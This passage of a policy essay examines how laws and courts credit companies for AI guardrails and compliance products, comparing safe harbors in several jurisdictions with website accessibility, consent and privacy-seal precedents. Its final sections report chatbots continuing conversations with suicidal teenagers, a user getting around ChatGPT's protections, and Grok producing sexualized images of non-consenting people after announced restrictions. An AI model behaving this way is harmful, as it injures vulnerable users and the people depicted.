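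They also wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, and two people working independently chose the same decision in every case. The automatic rules were cautious on these cases, and a general-purpose language model came closer to the human decisions. A company that uses such rules may therefore be safer but have to review many harmless actions.

Koch would reserve runtime rules for clear-cut duties. For duties that need judgment, such as ranking suppliers fairly, Koch recommends careful design, regular audits and human review of exceptions. Koch does not claim that runtime records alone can establish compliance, and suggests asking whether a control has "narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic". This approach answers the worry about symbolic compliance well, but it depends on someone at the company asking that question.

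### How far responsible AI has narrowed

Responsible AI seems to be narrowing in some companies, but mainly to what the law requires or what helps the product, rather than to what a vendor can switch on. The ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews lost arguments because they lacked authority, and they would have lacked it with or without a filter. In other respects, the field has broadened. Deng and colleagues found that some teams now look for bias while still deciding what to build, which few did in 2019.

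Software probably makes the narrowing easier. A blocklist is quick to install and doesn't require a product team to give up a feature, which gives it an advantage over redesigning the product or delaying the launch. But none of these studies compared companies before and after they bought a guardrail product, so there is no direct evidence that buying one displaces other work.

The danger is greatest in small firms. A large company may have ethics staff who raise problems that no product covers, even if they are often overruled. The counseling firm may know only the risks listed on its filter's settings page. An inspector could check by asking the firm to name a danger it has identified in the app that the filter has no setting for. If nobody can name one, the firm has probably used the vendor's categories as its risk assessment.

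## Where the law gives credit for having safeguards

For most of the period Edelman studied, no statute required judges to give employers credit for their procedures. Some legislatures now provide such credit through safe harbors, which are legal rules that reduce or remove a company's liability if it meets specified requirements.

A safe harbor can require the deference that Edelman criticized or prevent it, depending on what a company must show to qualify. Judges have to accept a filter without examining it if the law protects a company just for owning one, but they have to examine it if the company must show what it catches. Most existing rules fall between these two.

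### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary civil case, the person who sues must prove the accusation, usually by showing that it is more likely true than not. Three legal devices change what each side has to prove.

An affirmative defense lets a company escape liability even if the accusation is true, as long as the company proves certain other facts. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume a fact until the other side disproves it. To get the presumption, the company usually has to prove something simpler, such as that it holds a certificate.

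EU product law includes a presumption of conformity. If a product meets an officially recognized technical standard, the authorities assume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

| Device | What the company must prove | What the other side must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense | Every element of the defense | Nothing more, though it can contest the company's evidence |
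| Rebuttable presumption | The fact that triggers the presumption, if the law requires one | That the presumed fact is false |
| Presumption of conformity | That the product meets the standard | That the product breaks the law anyway |

Whether the law offers an affirmative defense or a presumption of care matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the counseling firm never measured how many at-risk users its filter missed. If the firm needs that number for an affirmative defense, the defense fails. If the law presumes that the firm took care, whoever disputes this has to prove otherwise without the number.

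### A written policy in Utah

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (House Bill 452, 2025) took effect that May. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those between a patient and a licensed therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help users manage mental health conditions. The law would probably cover the counseling app.

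The bill's official summary describes "rebuttable presumptions" for suppliers that meet its policy requirements, but the operative section creates an affirmative defense, so the counseling firm would have to prove that it qualified for the protection. The codified version, Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, has the same wording as the bill.

The firm would have to write a policy, put it into practice, file it with the state and pay a fee. It would also have to keep documentation of the models and training data behind the chatbot, its handling of users' data, and its continuing work on accuracy and safety. It would then have to show that it was complying with everything in the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation.

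The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do, and describe fifteen procedures. A purchased filter would help with two or three of these, such as responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The firm would still need to involve licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot. It would also need to test the chatbot before launch and regularly afterward to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional, which is a demanding comparison for so small a firm.

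Utah's defense deals well with decoupling. If the firm's filed policy promised that a person would review every flagged conversation within an hour, but nobody worked at night, the firm would lose the defense for a violation that happened overnight. But the defense also gives the firm a reason to promise less, so a cautious lawyer would replace "within an hour" with "promptly".

The defense deals less well with a policy that the firm follows but that doesn't protect anyone. The state has to provide a way to file policies, but the bill doesn't require anyone to approve them. The policy must describe how the supplier "ensures" various results. A judge could read that word as requiring proof that the testing was good enough to keep the risk down, or could accept a description of the testing and proof that the firm carried it out.

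The defense applies only to accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct, including practicing without a license, under Utah's law on licensed professions. It doesn't cover violations of the bill's own rules on privacy, advertising and telling users that they are talking to an AI. Those violations can bring fines of up to $2,500 each. The defense also doesn't apply if a family sues the firm for negligence.

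The policy could still influence a negligence case, because judges deferred to employers' procedures even where the Supreme Court had not made them formally relevant. The counseling firm's lawyer would show a judge the filed policy as a sign of care, despite the limits of the defense.

### A recognized framework in Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026. It presumes that everyone used reasonable care, and a company doesn't have to do anything to qualify. The act also protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" through one of four methods.

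Three of the four are clear: feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, testing, and following guidelines from state agencies. The fourth applies if the defendant "substantially complies" with the generative AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognized framework, and it ends with the words "an internal review process". NIST is a federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

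Lawyers have interpreted this clause differently. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with a framework as enough to qualify for a safe harbor. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower protection, for a company that finds a violation through its own risk review and also follows a framework.

The narrow reading fits the text better because it treats "an internal review process" as a way of discovering a violation, while the broad reading gives those words no function. Colorado's 2024 AI act, which had a similar clause, also supports the narrow reading. Its affirmative defense required a company to find and cure the violation and also to follow a framework such as NIST's.

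Under the broad reading, a firm that owns a filter but never reads its logs might escape liability by showing that its paperwork follows NIST's guidance. Under the narrow reading, someone at the firm must have found the problem, so reading the logs would help the firm more than just keeping them.

Even on the narrow reading, the clause is generous. Read literally, "feedback" includes a complaint from an injured user, and the clause doesn't require the company to fix what it finds. Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing. The company can avoid the lawsuit if it cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent another.

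The counseling firm would rarely need any of these protections, because the act's ban on encouraging self-harm covers only AI developed or deployed with that intention. A firm with a poor filter doesn't intend its users to hurt themselves. The act may have more effect through its investigations. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for "any metrics" the firm uses to evaluate its system and any known limitations. The firm would have to reveal its miss rate only if it had already measured it.

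Colorado has since dropped the framework defense. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the 2024 act. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law removes the earlier duties to manage risks and assess impacts. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, they can ask for an explanation, correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. Complying with the law is not a defense to a claim under any other law.

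A company can meet the duty to give advance notice by posting a prominent public notice. This leaves little room for symbolic compliance, because the duty requires nothing more. But the state gets that clarity by giving up the earlier law's more ambitious aim of making companies prevent discrimination.

The rule on human review is more substantial. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available evidence and not "default to the system output", so a name on an organizational chart would not be enough. Checking compliance will be difficult, however, because the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department to implement the law in its first year, assuming it would need less than half an additional employee.

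The counseling app would probably fall outside the law because it doesn't decide who gets a service. The law also exempts general chatbots, but only if they have an acceptable use policy that forbids using their output in important decisions. The policy alone isn't enough, because nobody may market, configure or intend the chatbot for such decisions either.

### A standard in the EU and a code in the UK

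Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems that meet harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials first review whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

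By December 2026, at least one standard, EN 18286, had passed this review. It describes how organizations should set up a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for developing and monitoring AI. It became applicable in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on managing AI risks, which matters more to the counseling firm, was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment.

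A presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. If the counseling app is high-risk and the firm follows EN 18286, the firm will have good evidence that it manages its work properly, but not that the app responds well to a user who hints at suicide. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) praises the standard for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". A process is easier to verify than a result, as the holders of ISO 14001 certificates showed.

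Harmonised standards are an official version of the process Edelman described. The employers Edelman studied influenced the law without being asked, whereas the EU asks standards bodies to work out what its law requires in practice, and companies' experts can take part. The Commission checks whether a standard is adequate before anyone gets credit for following it. This is an important safeguard, but the Commission does not review each firm that uses the standard.

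Rushing the standards could weaken them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the consultation on a draft is positive, the drafters can skip the final vote and leave the comments they received for the next version. Companies could then benefit from a presumption of conformity before a serious criticism of the standard had been addressed. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

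The authorities can still act against a system that meets a standard. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, they can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The UK gives companies more certainty. Section 49 of the Online Safety Act 2023 treats a service as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends for that duty in a code of practice. This is stronger than a presumption, because Ofcom can't rebut it by showing that the measures failed and would have to improve the code instead. A company can use other measures, but then has to show that they fulfill the duty.

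Ofcom's first codes took effect in 2025, and a few of their measures name a technology. One recommends that certain services use hash matching, software that compares uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images. A company can meet much of that measure by buying software. But the codes also recommend measures that no product supplies, such as making a named person accountable for safety. As passed in 2023, the act mainly covered search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that talks with one user at a time could fall outside it.

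### A certificate in Ohio's bill

Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would give some legal protection to companies whose AI systems pass an outside check. The state attorney general would license independent organizations to verify AI systems, and companies could apply to them voluntarily. If a verified system then injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that the company was not liable. The presumption would cover only the risks that the organization was licensed to verify and had verified in that system.

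The bill ties credit to results more closely than any of the American laws above. To get a license, a verification organization must define an acceptable level of each risk, choose "measurable outcome metrics" and set targets for them. It must keep monitoring the systems it has verified and withdraw its approval from a company that won't make the corrections it prescribes. The attorney general must find the organization's plan adequate and confirm that the organization is independent of the AI industry. For the counseling app, a plan might set a maximum miss rate for messages that hint at suicide and require a monthly test.

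The presumption would be very hard for an injured person to overcome. Suppose a verified counseling app missed a user's hints and she died. Her family would have to prove intentional or reckless misconduct, or one of several failures in the firm's dealings with the verifier, and that this conduct led to her death. Showing that the filter was poor or that the firm was merely careless would not be enough. The family would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

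The firm would lose its protection in some important cases. If it switched its filter from the strict setting to the looser one after verification and told nobody, it would probably have failed to disclose a material change in risk. The family could then defeat the presumption by proving that the change led to the death, but they would need the firm's internal records to discover the change.

The bill also requires the attorney general to revoke a verifier's license if a system it verified causes the kind of serious harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest justifies a chance to fix the problem first. This discourages lax verification, but it could also make verifiers avoid counseling apps, since even a good app with many at-risk users may eventually be involved in a death.

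### Features and test quotas in China

China's security standard for generative AI comes closest to a list of product features. The technical document TC260-003 set out the requirements in 2024, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Meeting these requirements helps them pass and get permission to operate, but does not protect them from lawsuits.

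The 2024 document calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. To pass, a service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer.

These quotas limit both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so a company can't pass by blocking everything. They would still allow a poor result in an app where crises are rare. If the counseling app's filter had error rates of exactly 5 percent, on a day with 100,000 conversations, 100 of them risky, it would miss five people at risk and raise about 5,000 false alarms, too many for a dozen employees to review.

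The service also prepares its own question bank, and it is more likely to pass if the questions are easy. Many of the risks in the standard concern political content that the Chinese government forbids. A service could therefore meet the quotas by reliably refusing to discuss politics, without getting any better at helping someone in distress.

### Evidence of quality in California and at the Justice Department

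California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025 and offer no safe harbor. If a job applicant sues over biased hiring software, the court can consider the employer's bias testing or lack of it. The rules refer to the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

In the terms Edelman and colleagues used for judges' opinions, this rule makes testing relevant without encouraging deference. If an employer showed that the vendor had tested the software two years ago on another company's applicants, a judge who followed the rule would consider the test's age and whether it covered people like the person suing. The employer couldn't replace the testing with a filter that removes slurs from a chatbot's answers, because the filter doesn't show whom the software rejects.

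The US Justice Department gives prosecutors similar instructions in *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it updated in September 2024 to cover AI risks. Prosecutors ask whether a company's compliance program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The answers can affect whether they bring charges and how large a penalty they seek. According to the guidance, misconduct can happen even under a good program, so a single failure doesn't prove that the program was a sham. But even good answers don't entitle a company to leniency.

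### The case for safe harbors

Under rules like these, a company can't be sure how much testing is enough until a prosecutor or judge decides. With a published standard, it knows what to do before it spends the money. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, EU lawmakers partly blamed delayed standards for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

Safe harbors can also encourage companies to look for problems. A firm that tests its filter and finds a miss rate of 40 percent has created evidence that a lawyer could use against it, so without protection the firm might prefer not to test. Texas's clause on testing removes some of that fear. This is probably the best argument for a safe harbor. It supports protecting companies that search for failures, especially if they must also fix what they find, but not protecting companies just for owning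 a guardrail product.

The argument about small firms is less convincing. The counseling firm can't afford a long lawsuit over the meaning of reasonable care and would welcome a clear list. But Utah's list includes therapists and regular testing, which a large competitor could pay for far more easily. If legislators shortened the list to what a dozen people can do in their spare time, it might contain little besides a policy and a filter. Giving small firms free test messages and a simple way to report the results would help them more.

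The main risk of a safe harbor is that companies work toward whatever earns the credit. If a document earns it, careless firms can now produce one cheaply with AI and keep the legal protection until the law changes.

Legislators can reduce this risk by making the credit depend on something a careless firm would fail to do. Utah requires the firm to follow its own policy, and Ohio's bill requires measured results. But Ohio's bill loses some of the benefit by making the presumption so hard to overcome. A family could defeat an ordinary rebuttable presumption by showing that the filter performed badly on messages like their daughter's. That would give companies less certainty but more reason to keep testing.

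### What a purchased guardrail could earn

None of these texts gives a company full credit just for buying a guardrail product. The table shows how much of each text a purchase could satisfy.

| Rule | Status | What earns credit | What a purchased guardrail could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | In force since May 2025 | A filed policy that the firm follows | Part of the response to acute risk |
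| Texas AI act | In force since January 2026 | Discovering a violation or, on the broad reading, following a framework | Logs in which someone might discover a violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No credit for following a framework | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | First standard applicable since October 2026; high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Meeting a harmonised standard | One control within a larger system |
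| UK Online Safety Act | First codes in effect since 2025 | Taking Ofcom's recommended measures | Most of a few measures, such as hash matching |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, as introduced | Verification by a licensed organization | Better results on the verifier's tests |
| China's security standard | National version in effect since November 2025 | Meeting feature and test requirements | The keyword list and some of the refusals |
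| California employment rules | In force since October 2025 | Good, recent testing and a response to the results | Nothing |
| US Justice Department guidance | Updated in September 2024 | A program that works in practice | Records that the firm could use to test the program |

The Chinese standard and the British codes come closest to giving credit for having safeguards, because they name features that a vendor can supply. Texas's general presumption of reasonable care is unusual because a company gets it without buying or doing anything.

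No rule now in force would settle a negligence suit against the counseling firm. A judge would have to decide whether the firm took reasonable care, with no statute specifying how much credit to give it for having a filter.

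## How regulators and courts have judged compliance products

Judges and regulators have already dealt with companies that bought software to comply with a law and cited that software when someone complained. Most of it was for websites. Some was supposed to make pages usable for blind people, and some collected visitors' consent to tracking. Companies could also pay for a seal certifying that they respected privacy.

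### Accessibility overlays

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled customers. Many blind people browse the web with screen readers, which read a page aloud but can't describe a photograph unless the site supplies a written description. Egan (2026), a lawyer who writes for businesses, reports more than 3,000 federal lawsuits over inaccessible websites in 2025.

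An overlay is a plug-in that adjusts a page while someone visits it, without permanently changing the site's code. The Israeli company accessiBe has sold one called accessWidget since 2019, usually for $490 a year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reproduced many of accessiBe's advertisements in its *Complaint* against the company. In them, accessiBe promised that one line of code would immediately meet 30 percent of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard, and that AI would deal with the other 70 percent within 48 hours. The plans also included a "Litigation Support Package" to help customers with their legal defense.

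WCAG has specific criteria that a person can test, such as whether every function works from a keyboard. The FTC relied on manual tests of sites that had installed accessiBe's widget. Photographs of steak and bison carried descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On a mortgage calculator, a screen reader read the 20 percent down payment as "text". Some keyboard users could enter a search box but not leave it. The FTC also alleged that the company's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked. The FTC gave no failure rate for the widget as a whole.

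The FTC's claims remain allegations because accessiBe settled without admitting them. The final order of April 2025 required the company to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant. In *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, accessiBe replies that the FTC relied on outdated information and possibly flawed tests, and that outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. It adds that the FTC never challenged the product's ability to make a site comply with the ADA. That last point is fair, because the FTC's case was about advertising and did not settle whether a shop that installed the widget had broken disability law.

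### What the widget was worth in court

The law firm Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using accessiBe have been sued over inaccessible websites. AccessiBe says no customer has ever lost a court case because the widget failed to make a site accessible. This may be true but mean little, because a business that pays to settle hasn't lost a court case. A complaint by some of the customers who were sued, reproduced in Karlin Law's *AccessiBe Has Been Sued*, alleges that such lawsuits rarely if ever reach a verdict.

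The company's best evidence is *Erkan v. Hidalgo*, a federal case in New York. Nihal Erkan, who is legally blind, said she could not use a plastic surgeon's website because of vague links, inaccurate image descriptions and unusable menus. Judge Frederic Block's *Memorandum and Order* dismissed her case because she had not shown a specific enough reason to return to the site, and because the surgeon's improvements had made her claim moot, leaving no live dispute to decide.

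In an affidavit, the surgeon's web developer described how, after the lawsuit began, he had audited the site, expanded the image descriptions, labeled the contact form's fields and adjusted the menu. He also mentioned an accessibility widget and a plan for monthly monitoring. Block concluded that the "audit and adjustments" were enough to assure the court that the problems would not recur.

On its website, accessiBe calls this a "landmark ruling". The company takes the phrase about the widget from Block's list of what the developer described and joins it to his later conclusion about what was sufficient, so the widget appears to be part of what satisfied the court. Block arguably counted the widget among the "adjustments", but he never singled it out or discussed what it did. In the terms used for employers' grievance procedures, the widget reached only the stage of reference, meaning that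 the judge mentioned it.

Block gave more weight to the developer's other work. He described the repairs in some detail, but he relied on the account of the man responsible for the website, and his opinion mentions no independent test with a screen reader. He came fairly close to deferring to an audit, though not to a product.

A vendor's account of a ruling can reach many more businesses than the ruling itself. Lauren Edelman described lawyers and consultants telling employers what would protect them in court. Here the vendor, accessiBe, gave that kind of advice itself, though it also tells readers further down the page not to rely solely on automation.

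In *Batista v PhotonLight.com, Inc* (Caloras 2024), an online shop asked a New York state court to dismiss a blind customer's lawsuit, arguing that it had carried out an accessiBe "compliance audit" and made the recommended changes. The audit it submitted was for a different company's website. Justice Robert Caloras called the document irrelevant and let the case continue. He rejected only this audit and did not rule on the customer's broader argument that overlays like accessiBe's widget are unreliable.

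In *Jones v. Moscot*, decided in March 2026, another federal judge in New York credited a much more substantial effort. The newsletter commentary *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026) recounts the case. Moscot, which sells glasses, had worked with the accessibility consultancy Level Access since May 2023. After a blind customer sued, the consultants investigated every barrier he alleged and reported that none prevented a screen reader user from buying the sunglasses he wanted. Moscot fixed one minor problem they found. The customer offered no evidence in reply, and the judge dismissed the case as moot.

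The judge's evidence was relevant because it addressed the particular barriers in dispute, but it came from a manager's declaration and a consultant Moscot was paying. National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer's Remediation Efforts* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs under this part of the ADA can win only an order to fix the problem, not damages. A repair can therefore end the federal case. Repairing the counseling app would not end a family's lawsuit over a death.

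Some private settlements reject overlays. LightHouse, an organization for blind people, sued the payroll company ADP while ADP was using an overlay from AudioEye. LFLegal's *HR and Payroll Software Leader ADP to Enhance Product Accessibility* (2021) quotes their agreement, under which overlays such as AudioEye's and accessiBe's "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility". Disability Rights Advocates' *LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired v. ADP TotalSource* reports that ADP hired an expert to find the barriers and then fixed them. The eyewear company Eyebobs, which used accessiBe, agreed in a proposed settlement to an extensive accessibility program with mandatory reporting, according to Level Access, which competes with overlay vendors. These agreements show what plaintiffs were able to demand, but they are not official rulings on what the law requires.

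Customers have begun to sue the vendors. In *Parikh v. accessiBe*, three small businesses say they bought accessiBe's widget, were sued anyway and asked for the promised legal support. According to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around*, they received an audit report stating that their sites were compliant, an assurance that the lawsuits were invalid, and a referral to a lawyer they would have to pay. The company's terms limited its liability to six months of fees or $50, whichever was greater. In March 2026 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claim proceed. He held that such a small cap could not protect accessiBe if it had been grossly negligent, and that the alleged results of its internal tests made gross negligence plausible, though the businesses still have to prove it.

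LFLegal describes a similar class action against UserWay, another overlay vendor. In early 2026, a magistrate judge recommended that the lawsuit's key claims go forward. Such lawsuits could give vendors a reason to advertise more carefully, but they could have less effect on guardrail vendors, which mostly avoid promising legal compliance.

### Consent banners

Under European law, a website generally needs a visitor's consent before it uses cookies to track them for advertising. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent management platforms display the cookie banner, record the visitor's choice and pass it on to advertisers. Vendors sell them as a way to meet these rules without building a system from scratch.

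For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019 and found 680 that used one of the five most common consent platforms. They checked these sites for minimal legal requirements, such as an active choice to consent, no boxes ticked in advance, and a way to refuse that was as easy as accepting. Only about 80 of the 680 sites (11.8 percent) passed.

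In a small experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. A website operator who wants more tracking therefore has a reason to choose a bad configuration. Customers can change so much on these platforms that, as the researchers point out, knowing the vendor reveals little about what visitors see. Buyers of guardrail products have similar freedom, though they are usually tempted to reduce false alarms rather than to collect more data.

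Nouwens and colleagues cite a study that found consent platforms reduced tracking, although 90 percent of the sites studied still used cookies that could identify individual visitors.

Regulators at first pursued website publishers. *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* (2022) reports that authorities in several countries, including France, Spain and Denmark, fined publishers for invalid consent. Many publishers had delegated consent collection to a vendor, but they were still responsible for it.

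The Belgian data protection authority examined the standard behind many of the banners. IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, had launched its Transparency and Consent Framework in 2018 to help websites and advertisers comply with the GDPR. In February 2022 the authority found that the framework broke the GDPR, partly because it gave people too little information about what they were agreeing to. It fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros. The association replied that it had only written a standard and was not responsible for the data.

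In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the framework's record of a person's choices can be personal data, and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it. A Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds in May 2025, but it reached much the same conclusions and kept the fine. It also held that IAB Europe was not responsible for everything advertisers did with the data afterward. By then IAB Europe had replaced the disputed version of the framework. The authorities treated the industry's compliance tool as relevant, but they examined it themselves and found it inadequate.

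A California case is closer to the counseling firm's situation. Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer, used outside software to let customers opt out of the sale of their personal data. According to Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Agency Continues Enforcement Spree with Todd Snyder Settlement*, the state's privacy agency alleged that the tool did not work for 40 days starting in late 2023. When customers clicked the link to their cookie preferences, the panel disappeared immediately. The site also did not process opt-out signals that some customers' browsers sent automatically.

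In its *Order of Decision* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency's board approved a settlement that fined a menswear retailer $345,178. The agency alleged that the company had relied on compliance tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation", as quoted by Inside Privacy. Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, said in Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025) that using a consent platform "doesn't get you off the hook for compliance".

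That is an explicit refusal to defer to a purchased product. But the case was easy because an official could discover the failure with one click, which would not be enough to reveal a self-harm filter's miss rate.

### Privacy seals

TRUSTe, founded in 1997, sold websites the right to display a seal showing that their privacy practices met its standards. It told the public that it checked certified companies every year. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman (not the sociologist of law) tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites by comparing lists of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that looked for problems such as spyware and spam. About 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other sites he examined.

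His explanation is adverse selection. A seal helps a site with a poor reputation more than one that people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, the less trustworthy sites will be most eager to buy it. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did better than average. SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified, since a company can follow its privacy policy and still send too much email, but visitors probably thought the seal covered more than compliance with that policy.

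In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement in which TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The agency alleged that the company had skipped the promised annual check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

In 2001, the FTC approved TRUSTe's program under US rules on children's online privacy, which treat a website as compliant if it follows the guidelines of an approved industry program. This was closer to deference than anything the overlay or consent vendors obtained. It was not complete deference, because the FTC reviewed the guidelines before approving them and sites had to follow them, not just display a seal. But the FTC left much of the checking to TRUSTe. After the settlement, it kept the program's approval in place and required more detailed reports from the company.

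The table shows how long each of these products was available before an authority took formal action against the company or association behind it.

| Product | Launched | Formal action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe's seal | 1997 | FTC settlement, 2014 | 17 years |
| IAB Europe's consent framework | 2018 | Belgian decision, 2022 | 4 years |
| accessWidget | 2019 | FTC order, 2025 | 6 years |

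The delay occurred even though tests were available. Edelman published his results eight years before the FTC settled with TRUSTe, and Nouwens and colleagues could examine hundreds of consent banners in three days. Customers had no strong reason to look for faults in a product they had bought for reassurance, and most of the people harmed by the faults did not know which vendor was responsible.

### The chatbot lawsuits

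The best-known lawsuits over AI safeguards concern protections that developers built into their own chatbots. No defendant in these cases cited a guardrail product bought from a vendor in its defense.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of talking with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She alleged that the company had released a dangerous product to children without adequate protection. On the day she sued, the company announced new safety measures and said it had recently added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they type certain phrases.

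In court, the company argued mainly that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she held that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design. The missing protections, such as a check on users' ages, were therefore relevant to whether the app was defective. She did not decide whether it was defective, or whether a helpline pop-up would have been enough. No court will now decide those questions in Garcia's case, because the company and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar cases on undisclosed terms.

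Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged 377 messages in his conversations with ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. If this is true, the detector worked and the failure came after detection. A firm that buys a filter and sets it to detect harmful messages without acting on them could produce the same record.

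OpenAI said that ChatGPT directs people in distress to crisis helplines, but acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, the company denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protections. No court had yet ruled on those safeguards. A judge who weighed the 100 warnings against the rest of the conversations would be treating them as relevant, whereas accepting them as proof of reasonable care without that comparison would be deference.

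In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Elon Musk's xAI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. A list of a chatbot's features would not be a good answer. The order requested information and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

Users of the social network X can ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit pictures. Around the start of 2026, many used it to undress real women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok's account on X posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards". X then limited image editing on the network to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

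Ofcom, the UK regulator, had opened a formal investigation two days earlier. Ofcom was examining whether X had assessed the risk to its British users before changing the service, and whether it had taken appropriate steps to keep them from seeing illegal images. It called the new measures a "welcome development" but continued its investigation.

California's attorney general also opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing such images. On January 26, the European Commission began formal proceedings into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of introducing Grok's features in the EU. By late February 2026, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had published findings on whether Grok's safeguards were adequate.

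Regulators had good reason not to rely on X's announcement of new restrictions on Grok. After the announcement, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. In the first round, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests. The reporters chose the requests, so this is not the failure rate for ordinary users. But it is strong evidence that an announced safeguard can work poorly, and a few reporters found this without special access.

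### What the published record leaves out

No published ruling, order or settlement has come to light in which an authority either accepted a purchased AI guardrail as sufficient to show compliance or examined one and rejected it. The companies in the chatbot and Grok cases built their own safeguards, so the closest precedents for purchased guardrails are still the cases about website tools.

The absence of a ruling is not very reassuring. Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta all introduced their guardrail products in 2023 or 2024, and the website tools were on the market for at least four years before an authority acted against the companies that sold them. Published enforcement cases also come disproportionately from visible failures. California fined Todd Snyder after its tool broke. If another retailer had answered an official's letter by naming a reputable consent platform, and the official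 had closed the case, there would be no fine and probably no public document.

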